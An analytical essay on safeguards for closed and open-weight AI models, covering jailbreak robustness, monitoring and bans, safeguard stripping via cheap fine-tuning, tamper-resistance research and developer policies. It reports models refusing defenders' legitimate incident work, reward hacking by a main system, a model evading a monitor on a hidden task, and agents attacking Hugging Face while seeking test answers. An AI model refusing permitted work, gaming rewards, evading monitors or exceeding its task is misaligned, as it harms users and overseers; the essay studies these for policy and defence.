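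Developers increasingly use one model to train or supervise another, and if the first model is easy to fool, it causes problems even without a human attacker. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organization FAR.AI, calls the first model a helper and the second the main system.

Suppose a developer trains a main system to summarize books and has a helper score each summary. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores. If the helper overrates summaries that sound confident, the main system will learn to sound confident even when it is wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen without any intent to deceive, because training finds the helper's weakness by trial and error. People can reduce the problem by correcting the helper during training.

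The essay ranks vulnerable helpers as more worrying than vulnerable main systems, because a vulnerable helper can distort the main system's goals. An aligned main system that outsiders can trick is not necessarily dangerous, especially if it can improve itself and repair the fault. The essay supports this ranking with a table of risks it calls subjective. The ranking favours work on monitors and scoring models over work on a chatbot's refusals, but some of that work also protects closed models, because their classifiers are helpers too.

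Anthropic more recently tested whether Mythos 5.1 could complete a hidden task without a monitor running on Opus 4.8 detecting it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts in one setting and 13.9% in another. Anthropic uses such monitors on its own systems, so it would benefit from a better one even if every malicious person used an open-weight model.

### The developers' commercial interest

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and free alternatives threaten that business. The investor David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "regulatory capture". He says Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, and that those rules would eliminate competition from startups and open-source models (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

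Amodei replies that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, and that he opposes one. This is a fair answer to the charge that he wants a ban, but the mandatory testing he proposes could also help Anthropic. If a closed model fails a biology test, its developer can add classifiers and try again, but users can remove any safeguard added to an open-weight model. Mandatory testing might therefore keep the most capable open-weight models off the market even if no law singles them out.

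There is also evidence that Anthropic's warnings have hurt its business. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) describes a Financial Times count in which five of every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Critics say the warnings helped prompt the US government to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. If they are right, the warnings lost the company customers. That wouldn't prove Anthropic was disinterested, because a company can misjudge a strategy it adopted for profit.

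OpenAI's conduct is better evidence that developers have reasons besides hostility to open weights for guarding their models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed the letter against restricting open-weight models, and that Anthropic was the only leading developer to refuse. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced its limits on Astra's hacking functions. It had taken much the same precautions as Anthropic, which critics accuse of trying to suppress open-weight models. OpenAI still had commercial reasons to be careful, because a serious attack carried out with its model would damage its reputation.

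Outsiders have reason to check developers' evidence because developers have a stake in what it shows, particularly about how dangerous their models are and how well the safeguards work. The British government's AI Security Institute and METR, an independent testing organization, were among those that examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. antirez thinks this kind of decision should not rest with one company, and wants an international body of experts that governments recognize. Amodei now asks for something similar within national law. Mathur reports that Amodei wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test frontier models, and regulators to have the power to stop a company from training or releasing one. Those rules would also apply to Anthropic.

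## The case for putting other protections first

A developer that can't prevent every jailbreak can still catch people who use them, and defenders can prepare for attacks that no developer stops. Several writers therefore see options besides perfecting a closed model's refusals or giving up on safeguards, but they disagree about which protections should come first.

### Catching users before they finish

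Greenblatt set out his full plan in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The plan depends on the difference between refusing a request and banning the person who sent it. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests but lets users retry without limit. A patient user can eventually get every answer, with about 20 attempts for each. Now suppose the model answers everything, but a monitor catches 5% of dangerous requests and the developer bans whoever sent them. On average, the monitor catches a user at the twentieth dangerous request. The monitor is far worse than the first model at judging a single request, but the bans can stop a project that needs hundreds of answers.

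Greenblatt expected biological terrorists to need that many because he pictured a small group without top experts, who would get stuck repeatedly and need the equivalent of many hours of advice. In a footnote, he considered the possibility that one to 30 very good answers would be enough. He doubted it but said it might be a crux, and the arithmetic supports that. A monitor with a 5% chance of catching each request would catch a user who needs 30 answers about 79% of the time, but one who needs ten only about 40% of the time. If dangerous projects are that short, the developer has to block the answers rather than rely on catching the user, so jailbreak robustness matters much more.

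For biology, Greenblatt wanted the developer to first remove the riskiest material from the main model's training data. Researchers who needed that material would prove their identity with something like a passport, then use a separate model at perhaps five times the price. Several monitors, trained differently or shown different parts of the text, would check each conversation, so that wording that fooled one might not fool the others. Experts would read the most suspicious requests, and the developer would permanently ban anyone they caught and refer attempted terrorism to the FBI. An attacker would have little chance to improve a jailbreak by trial and error, because the first failures could get the account banned.

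Greenblatt also considered a case in which 200 groups tried, each with a 0.6% chance of success, and about one would succeed. He suggested that if more than three investigations into attempted weapons were open at once, the developer should shut down the biology service or make its monitoring substantially more reliable.

### Why hacking needs different measures

Thousands of people already hack for a living, so Greenblatt expected AI to add to cybercrime mainly by making their labour cheaper. He guessed that a developer could keep the damage below $100 million by keeping criminal requests below about 100,000, which implies average damage of $1,000 per request. On that estimate, a developer can miss many individual crimes as long as it notices when the total is growing, whereas missing one project in biology could be catastrophic.

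| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Requests needed for unacceptable harm | Hundreds, possibly thousands | About 100,000 |
| Where the skill is available | A separate, restricted model | The main model, since removing the skill is probably impossible |
| Identity checks | Required | Desirable, but perhaps impractical for every user |
| Requests that people review | The most suspicious 0.1% to 1% | The most suspicious 0.01% |
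| Response to growing misuse | Close the service or improve monitoring | Introduce identity checks |

The estimate for hacking depends on models not being vastly better than human hackers, and it is less credible now that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws without step-by-step guidance. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13 (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Most of the actions failed, but the failures didn't stop the attack. A monitor would have had many chances to notice an attack like this, but human reviewers would have had only days to respond. Greenblatt's suggestion that developers pause accounts with many requests awaiting review now looks more important than it did in 2024.

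O'Gara objected that attackers can fool the monitors too, citing published tests in which attackers often beat detection systems in at least half of their attempts. Greenblatt suspected that those attackers had been able to experiment, which bans would prevent. O'Gara agreed that bans would probably help a lot, but as far as he knew, Anthropic did not ban people for attempting misuse at the time, so nobody had tested that part of the plan.

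He proposed a trial in which researchers would hide 100 malicious requests among a trillion and give the defenders a limited budget for human review. Reviewing the most suspicious 0.01% would mean reading 100 million requests. At 15 seconds each, that would take about 200 full-time reviewers a year. A large company could afford that, but it would be worthwhile only if the monitors ranked most of the malicious requests near the top.

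Developers have since adopted much of the plan, but it depends on the chance of catching a competent attacker on any one request, which Anthropic's totals of banned accounts don't measure.

### What defenders need

On July 24, 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft hosts. It had 25 signatories at launch, according to Fortune (2026), and more than 270 by August 3. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads it as an attempt to prevent American limits on open-weight models. Companies had reason to expect such limits, because in June the government had used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after receiving reports of a jailbreak.

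The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. They also consider reliance on closed models dangerous in itself, because outsiders may be unable to see when a closed model fails, and if a few companies supply everyone, a failure at one of them affects many people. With open weights, many more researchers can look for weaknesses and develop safeguards.

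The letter compares open-weight models to open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and improve. The comparison works better for finding weaknesses than for fixing them, because people who misuse a model won't install a safer version. Defenders' need for strong models doesn't settle whether developers should publish the weights, since a closed developer can give vetted defenders access. In his reply, Amodei disputed that broad access necessarily favours defence.

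The intrusion at Hugging Face is the best available test of whether vetted access is enough. The AI system the company used to sort security alerts flagged the break-in, and AI then let the staff reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Anthropic's models had refused much of that work, Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, so the staff needed another model to do it that quickly. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or flag their accounts during an incident. His business is built on open models, so he has a commercial reason to stress this, but the complaint is reasonable.

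Strict refusals can hurt defenders more than attackers because defenders have less time. Someone planning a break-in can spend weeks looking for a jailbreak or setting up another model. A company that discovers intruders on its network may have hours. Hugging Face had the expertise and hardware to run a large model itself, but many companies would not.

Greenblatt's alternative could hurt the same people. Under his plan, the developer would permanently ban anyone reviewers caught trying to jailbreak a model. An investigator who submits real attack commands, gets a refusal and rewords the request might look like someone attempting a jailbreak. Identity checks would help if the investigator had completed them before the incident. OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for security work, but only after the incident.

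Even immediate access would not have removed the need to send sensitive data to another company. The logs contained references to stolen passwords and other credentials, which Hugging Face kept in-house by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. For defenders with data this sensitive, a model they can run themselves would still have this advantage even if closed models' refusals were better targeted.

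### Ng's reading of the attack

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent teacher of machine learning, concluded in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) that open models make cyber defence easier and so increase safety. He based this on an incident in which a closed model attacked Hugging Face, other closed models failed to help because of their guardrails, and an open model assisted the defence. He still wanted models to refuse some requests, such as those for detailed directions to hurt someone or for clearly criminal acts. But he compared a model to a hammer, whose effects depend more on whether people use it responsibly than on how it was made, and wanted more attention to how people use models.

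The defense in this incident supports his argument, but the attack is weaker evidence against safeguards, because OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test and switched off the classifiers it uses on its public products. The attack shows what strong models can do when their safeguards are weak or absent, and anyone could remove the safeguards from an equally capable open-weight model. OpenAI's models were looking for answers to a test and had not been instructed to attack Hugging Face, so the incident was an accident as well as a warning about misuse.

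Ng's distinction between acceptable and unacceptable refusals also leaves out difficult cases. A request to plan a robbery is clearly criminal, but Hugging Face's log was harder to classify. Responsible use depends on who the user is, so Ng's approach seems to need the identity checks and monitoring that closed services can provide more easily.

David Sacks used the same incident to argue more simply that American companies have no reason to limit their models on tasks that Chinese models will do anyway. He also cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that this was one user's report and not a benchmark. Even if the report is accurate, Sacks's argument covers only tasks that open-weight models do well enough.

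It is unclear from one incident how much blocked requests hinder defenders overall, especially since these defenders quickly found a substitute. Anthropic's later decisions to block fewer requests suggest that others besides Hugging Face had the same problem.

### Leaks and accidents at closed developers

antirez believes AI could cause human extinction, yet he calls open-weight models the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading company, while staff are testing a model whose power they have misjudged. He cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of how this could happen, though he considers its actual consequences minor.

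He also worries about leaks. A closed model is only a few terabytes of data, so one malicious person with access could release it. Developers normally publish open weights after testing them and after similar models have been available as a service for some time. A leak could happen before either, and could include a model its developer never intended to release.

This shows that a leak could be worse than a planned release, but the total risk also depends on how often each happens. Companies routinely publish open weights, while Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of closed weights when they wrote. A rare leak could still account for most of the risk if the leaked model were dangerous enough, but antirez doesn't estimate how likely a leak is or how dangerous the model would be.

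His ranking also depends on developers leaving dangerous branches of science out of an open model's training. He thinks such a model could remain useful for other work, and that a user could not supply the missing knowledge by pasting documents into a request, because a model can process only so much text at once. But the commenter who answered Greenblatt thought someone could add the knowledge cheaply through further training. One of the two dangers antirez fears most is a few individuals causing a catastrophe with a virus. If they could retrain a published model for that purpose, open weights would contribute to the danger.

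Still, he points to protections that jailbreak resistance can't replace. Preventing theft and containing models during tests would matter even if no customer could get past a refusal.

### Waiting for a warning

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), Scott Alexander is neutral about open-weight models for now. He expects governments to restrict them eventually, but he thinks people worried about AI catastrophe should not spend political capital on demanding this in advance. He argues that societies hate paying to prepare for a disaster but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once a small one has happened, citing the September 11 attacks and Covid-19. He therefore thinks people should campaign for preventive action only where acting after the first small disaster would be too late.

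He thinks a hostile superintelligent AI meets this condition, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, but that criminal hacking does not. Hackers might use open-weight models to do billions of dollars of damage, but he expects governments to step in long before the internet stops working. This fits Greenblatt's view that causing very large cyber damage takes a huge number of requests, which gives society time to notice.

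Alexander finds biological terrorism more frightening, but he observes that of the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists, the median killed nobody. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective. He imagines an attack killing two people instead of one, after which the government would panic and ban everything.

He admits that accepting such losses sounds callous. He accepts them partly because he thinks the alternative would fail, since the coalition for open weights is large and committed, and partly because he sees value in people owning AI that no company can restrict. He would still support good policies that happened to limit open weights, as long as their supporters were honest about that effect.

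The American government's treatment of Fable 5 only partly fits his theory. The government reacted quickly, but it was responding to reports of a jailbreak, not to a disaster. It was also restricting a product that one company controlled, which is much easier than restricting weights that people have already downloaded.

### When capability outruns the warnings

Alexander thinks the best objection to his own argument is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. For example, suppose serious attempts occur at random, once every two years on average, and the thousandfold increase comes six months after the doubling. The chance of no attempt in those six months is about 78%.

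Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. In the example, if attempts became four times as frequent, the chance of no warning would fall to about 37%. It would fall below 1% only if attempts happened about once a month. These rates are invented, but they show that his reply is reassuring only if attempts become much more frequent or AI progresses more slowly. Attackers also need time to prepare, so a group that begins work with the weaker model might not strike until the stronger one is available. Investigators would then have to discover that AI had helped.

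It also matters whom AI helps first. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* ties the risk to whom the tools help most, and notes that the average American mass shooter has no particular expertise or resources. We might see a series of failed or minor attacks if AI first helps many people like that a little. But if it first helps a few skilled groups a lot, the first attack anyone notices could be large. We can learn little about that second case from the median death toll on Wikipedia's list.

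Alexander's other reply is that hacking alone will alarm people enough to act. It might, but people can learn different lessons from the same attack. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on July 16, and within days Ng and Sacks were citing it as a reason to favour open models or loosen closed ones. Because closed models carried out the attack, their reaction is only weak evidence of how people would respond to a disaster caused by open-weight models.

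Open weights also make late action less effective, because a ban would not remove the copies people already have. The warning has to come before somebody publishes the dangerous model, which may be long before anyone uses it in an attack.

Monitoring closed models could give an earlier warning. If Alexander is right that the best closed models are about six months ahead, some dangerous projects may appear there first, and a developer can report an attempt before anyone is hurt. Anthropic's September report about Claude and biological weapons is one such warning. Waiting is therefore safer if ambitious attackers still try closed models first.

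## What determines the value of a closed model's safeguards

Much of the disagreement over closed-model safeguards is about how much an attacker loses by having to switch to another model. A short calculation with invented numbers can show which quantities affect that loss, but not how large they are.

Suppose an attacker tries a closed model first. Call the chance that they get its help despite the safeguards j, for jailbreak. If they fail, they fall back on a stripped model. Their attack succeeds with probability c if they have the closed model's help and with probability o if they have only the stripped model's, where o is no higher than c. Their total chance of success is:

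jc + (1 − j)o

Suppose an attacker succeeds 10% of the time with the closed model's help (c) and 4% of the time with the stripped open-weight model's help (o). With weak safeguards, the attacker jailbreaks the closed model 80% of the time (j = 0.8) and otherwise uses the stripped model, so 8.8% of attempts succeed (8% with the closed model's help and 0.8% with the stripped model's). If the developer lowers j to 0.2, 5.2% succeed. The better safeguards prevent 3.6 successful attacks per 100 attempts, which is the cut in j multiplied by the difference between c and o (0.6 × 6 percentage points).

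If a better open-weight model then raises o to 9%, the same cut in j lowers the total only from 9.8% to 9.2%. The developer's jailbreak tests would show the same progress as before, but it would prevent a sixth as many attacks.

### What goes into each number

j is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, counting all the retries an attacker is willing to make. With 20 independent attempts at 5% each, j is about 64%, and halving the chance per attempt lowers j only to about 40%. Measured values of j come from tests in which skilled people keep trying.

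To estimate c and o, testers need to know what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling models that could cause severe harm, calls for testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Tse and colleagues ask developers of open-weight models to go further and measure what a well-resourced user could get the model to do by fine-tuning it.

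The value of o also depends on what people do after a refusal. If half of the blocked attackers give up and the other half switch, the average o falls from 4% to 2%, and the same cut in j saves 4.8 points instead of 3.6. (This assumes that those who give up would have had no chance without a model.)

In these terms, Uren thinks o is already close to c for ordinary hacking, while O'Gara's case for robustness assumed that c would stay well above o for the worst harms. People who would rather secure computer systems or prepare for outbreaks want to lower both c and o. If their defences halved both numbers, an attacker facing weak safeguards would succeed 4.4% of the time, less than the 5.2% for strong safeguards without those defences. Strong safeguards would then lower the success rate by 1.8 percentage points instead of 3.6.

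Tse and colleagues include this in their test for releasing a model. They use "societal resilience" to mean a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI, and they think the same model can be acceptable to release in a resilient society but not in a fragile one.

### When the developer catches people

So far, a blocked attacker has lost nothing except the closed model. But the developer may notice the attempt and report it. Let d be the chance that this stops a blocked attacker before they can use a stripped model. The total chance of success becomes:

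jc + (1 − j)(1 − d)o

The table shows how many attacks the developer prevents by cutting j from 0.8 to 0.2 when c is 10%.

| Success with a stripped model (o) | Attacks prevented per 100 attempts if d is zero | If d is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 9% | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0 | 1.2 |

A closed model's safeguards keep some value even when a stripped open-weight model is just as good, because the developer can catch people who try to misuse the closed model. However, an attacker who knows that the two are equally good has no reason to use the closed one. The developer would catch only people who did not know about stripped models or who thought nobody was monitoring them.

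An attacker faces a harder choice when the closed model is better than the stripped one. With o at 4% and j at 0.2, the attacker does better by trying the closed model first as long as d is below 37.5%. Above that, a well-informed attacker goes straight to the stripped model and succeeds 4% of the time. The developer doesn't catch this attacker, but their chance of success is less than half what it would have been with weak safeguards and no monitoring. A closed model's safeguards can't lower that chance below o, because the attacker can always use the stripped model instead.

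Monitoring can also catch people whose jailbreaks worked. OpenAI's framework lists monitoring as a separate protection from robustness. If monitors stopped a fifth of successful jailbreakers in the example with weak safeguards, the closed model's contribution would fall from 8% to 6.4%.

In a November 2026 document, OpenAI described how it looks for such people, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). After a release, AI agents and human reviewers search for users involved in cyber or biological misuse, and they can combine information from several accounts. Splitting a project among accounts to avoid suspicion would therefore help an attacker less. We can still infer little about d from this, because d depends on what investigators and police can do about a person once OpenAI has found them.

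### How long the difference lasts

Suppose a new closed model raises an attacker's chance of success at some kind of attack to 10%, while open-weight models are almost no help with it. An open-weight model catches up four months later. If people attempt the attack twice a month, they make eight attempts in between. Cutting j from 0.8 to 0.2 then prevents 8 × 0.6 × 10%, or 0.48 successful attacks. Doubling either the lag or the rate of attempts would double that figure.

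Some of the blocked attackers will wait for an equally good open-weight model, though. On average, the better safeguards block 4.8 more of the eight attackers, which prevents 0.48 successful attacks. If half of those 4.8 attackers try again once they can get the open-weight model, they will succeed 0.24 times on average. If defenders have used the four months to halve the attack's chance of working, that falls to 0.12.

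### Fixed and moving danger

The value of safeguards over many years depends most on whether models become dangerous once or keep becoming dangerous in new ways.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can guide a beginner through making a known weapon, and greater ability adds little after that. Closed models reach this level first, and open-weight models follow four months later. The closed models' safeguards protect people during those four months. Afterwards, anyone can get the same help from a stripped open-weight model, and newer closed models offer the beginner little more, so the safeguards are useful only for catching attackers.

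If each new level of ability makes possible an attack that was out of reach before, the best closed models will always be ahead in something that matters, and each advance will open a new period when only they have the ability. With one such advance a year for five years and the same invented numbers, the safeguards would prevent 2.4 successful attacks instead of 0.48. Closed-model safeguards would keep their value, but the world would become steadily less safe because stripped models would gain each of the older dangerous abilities in turn.

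OpenAI's framework has two danger levels, which suggests that OpenAI expects more than one window. A model at the "High" level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, while one at the "Critical" level creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model helps beginners create known threats. A Critical model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the whole process of making a threat without human intervention. Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons also separate help for beginners from help with new weapons.

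Hacking looks closer to the moving case, because software companies fix the flaws that last year's models could find, so attackers need a better model to find more. The danger from beginners using known biological agents looks closer to the fixed case. If so, once an open-weight model reached the required capability, closed-model safeguards would permanently lose most of their value against beginners, though they could still matter against expert teams.

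### How company policies treat other developers' models

Developers face the same calculation when they decide how strict to be. OpenAI's threshold for beginners in biology is based on how much a model adds to the tools available in 2021, and the company kept that baseline in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet newer laws. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Because these baselines are fixed, a closed model's danger rating doesn't fall when somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model. The ratings are closer to a measure of c than of the difference between c and o. The companies consider other developers' models later, when they decide what safeguards a dangerous model needs or whether to proceed with it.

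OpenAI has a clause that allows it to lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and provide evidence that they are.

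Almost any safeguard is more protective than a stripped model's, so the last condition is easy to meet when the comparison is with open-weight releases. The condition about overall risk is harder to meet, but OpenAI doesn't say how large an increase would be meaningful. In the example with o at 9%, raising j from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.6 successes per 100 attempts. Even that increase could matter, because OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

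When OpenAI introduced this clause, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it and quoted the company's statement that it "may adjust" its requirements. The next sentence of OpenAI's announcement lists the conditions for doing so. The clause may not last in its current form. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the whole framework, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

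Anthropic has changed its approach more fundamentally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. That commitment did not depend on what competitors did. In the version in force since July 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone.

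Anthropic can now justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. If it does so when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

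This rule governs whether to proceed and doesn't directly permit weaker safeguards. For models that could help beginners with chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its protections at least as robust as they are now, whatever competitors do. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, points out that these reports let the company signal that the industry's overall risk has become unacceptable.

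Google DeepMind considers other models in its ordinary release decisions. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. This is the case where o is close to c. The passage does not include OpenAI's conditions about announcing a change and remaining more protective. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticizes the framework more generally for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

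### When each developer cites the others

There is a reasonable case for letting developers take other models into account. When o is close to c, strict safeguards prevent few attacks but still obstruct security researchers and biologists. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do useful safety research. If a company is going to take other models into account, it is better for outsiders to know the conditions beforehand.

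But a developer can easily get the calculation wrong. If it believes o is 9%, it will expect relaxed safeguards to add 0.6 successes per 100 attempts. If o is really 4%, they will add 3.6. The developer also has a commercial reason to prefer the higher estimate of o, because relaxed safeguards annoy fewer customers.

A more serious worry is that each developer's decision about safeguards affects how much the next developer's safeguards are worth. Suppose two companies offer equally capable closed models, and an attacker tries one, then the other, then a stripped model. With c still at 10%, o at 4%, and the two jailbreak attempts independent, the attacker succeeds about 6.2% of the time if j is 0.2 at both companies. If one company relaxes its safeguards and its j rises to 0.8, the attacker succeeds about 9.0% of the time.

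The other company now sees that people it blocks can get nearly the same help from the first company. If it relaxes its safeguards too, the total rises only to 9.8%, so it can truthfully say that its decision added less than one point. But the two decisions together added 3.6 points. Neither company can reverse much of that increase alone, because restoring its safeguards while the other's stay relaxed lowers the total by only 0.7 points. Google DeepMind acknowledges the general problem, writing that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

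Developers of open-weight models can make the same argument about closed models, since Tse and colleagues count closed models when they judge a release's marginal risk. They recommend the most intensive testing for a release that surpasses the best closed models and lighter measures for one well below them. A closed developer could then relax its safeguards because of an open-weight release that was itself justified by comparison with closed models. Tse and colleagues see part of this danger and want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

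Anthropic has also made two commitments meant to push companies towards stronger safeguards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it. If all competitors with models able to automate AI research can show that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, delaying its own models if necessary. The second commitment requires strong evidence about every such competitor, so it would not bind Anthropic if even one developer published the weights of an equally advanced model without a convincing case that it was safe.

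## How safeguards are removed from model weights, and attempts to prevent it

An attacker refused by a closed model can switch to a stripped model only if someone has made one. Currently, someone nearly always has, because removing refusals takes few resources and anyone can copy the result. Researchers are trying to make removal harder, and their best results come from controlling what a model learns in the first place. This approach looks more promising for biology than for hacking.

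### Why refusals come off easily

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes safety training as often acting like a "wrapper" around the abilities underneath. If a supermarket trains its cooking assistant to decline questions about wine, somebody who wants it to answer them again only has to undo the habit of declining, not teach it about wine. The assistant learned that habit from far less text than it needed to learn about wine.

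Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. A company that trains a model on its own customer-service records might unknowingly offer the public a model with weaker safeguards.

### From $200 to ten minutes

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. Parameters are the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) describe this result and one from Yang and colleagues, who needed only about 100 examples to remove the safeguards of the models they tested.

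Researchers then put more hope in unlearning, which is further training meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. This was more discouraging than the results on refusals. Unlearning, unlike refusal training, was supposed to remove knowledge, but a model that recovers a subject from so few examples had probably never lost it.

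By 2026, removing safeguards no longer took much skill. In May, Financial Times journalists stripped them from Llama 3.3, another Meta model with 70 billion parameters, in less than ten minutes and without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The creator of the software they used said people had made more than 3,500 stripped models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. He also said he had stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

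These are his own counts of his software's success. One user or automated system may also download the same model many times, and the totals don't show who wants these models or why. But the counts are consistent with the thousands of models that Hugging Face lists under a search term for models without refusals. Google told the newspaper that this kind of removal was a known challenge for all open models, and that it rigorously tested its own models before release.

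### What a stripped model can still do

Removing refusals would matter less if it also made the model much less capable. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested this for FAR.AI in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, using two families of open-weight models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the versions with refusals removed complied with up to 95%.

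Removing the refusals hardly changed the models' knowledge, as measured by a multiple-choice test on biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. The smallest Llama model got about 55% of the answers right and the largest about 85%, with or without refusals.

Dombrowski and colleagues then multiplied each model's accuracy by its rate of compliance to estimate how much dangerous help it would give. For example, a model that gets 85% of the answers right and complies with 4% of dangerous requests scores about 0.03. If someone strips it so that it complies with 95%, it scores about 0.81. Nearly all the original Llama models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, but the larger stripped models scored higher than the smaller ones. A developer who tested only the versions with refusals could therefore miss the increase in danger from small stripped models to large ones.

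Removing a model's refusals sometimes made its answers worse. One method typically lowered answer quality on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Another method made almost no difference, so an attacker can avoid the loss.

The estimate is rough, because answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than guiding someone through a long project. Trivia questions also don't test whether a stripped model still works well over hours of hacking. The results are good evidence that stripping leaves knowledge intact, but weaker evidence about how well the model performs the difficult tasks that matter most for severe misuse.

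### Fine-tuning services for closed models

The paid fine-tuning services for some closed models have had the same weakness. Toh and Jain describe how Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's safeguards through its developer's fine-tuning service.

The developer can inspect the customer's training data. Because the altered model still runs on the developer's servers, the developer can also use classifiers to check its answers, and can withdraw the model.

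Inspection can miss harmful training examples because customers can disguise them as ordinary ones. Casper and colleagues still list reliable detection of disguised training data as an open problem. Attackers can therefore use a fine-tuning service to get around a closed model's refusals, but they have to submit their training data to the developer, who can inspect it.

### Training models to resist tampering

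The most direct defense is to train a model so that later training can't easily remove its refusals. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning during training, each time adjusting the model so that it would still refuse afterwards. Another approach links harmful and useful abilities, so that fine-tuning on harmful material produces a model that will answer harmful requests but performs too poorly in general to be much use.

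Researchers who propose such defences often report that the defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked the defences, the best ones lasted only several hundred training steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights and can use many examples, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but several hundred steps is still very little training. Models that resist this training for longer also tend to lose general knowledge and fluency.

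Attackers may not need further training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) raised the success rate of attacks on models with either of these defences from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports substantial increases in harmful answers from three open-weight models, including one with a self-damaging defence.

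Kuo and colleagues point out that such defences assume an attacker must teach the model something harmful. But the model has usually learned the material in pretraining, so the attacker only has to make it answer. The researchers added a further round of protective training, which lowered the success rates of their attacks by 10% to 20% but left the knowledge in the model.

It is also hard to tell whether a defence works. Qi, Wei and colleagues examined several defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and concluded that tests can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are. They advise researchers to limit their claims to specific, well-tested kinds of attack. A developer's claim that a model is tamper-resistant is therefore hard to judge without knowing which attacks the model resisted and who carried them out.

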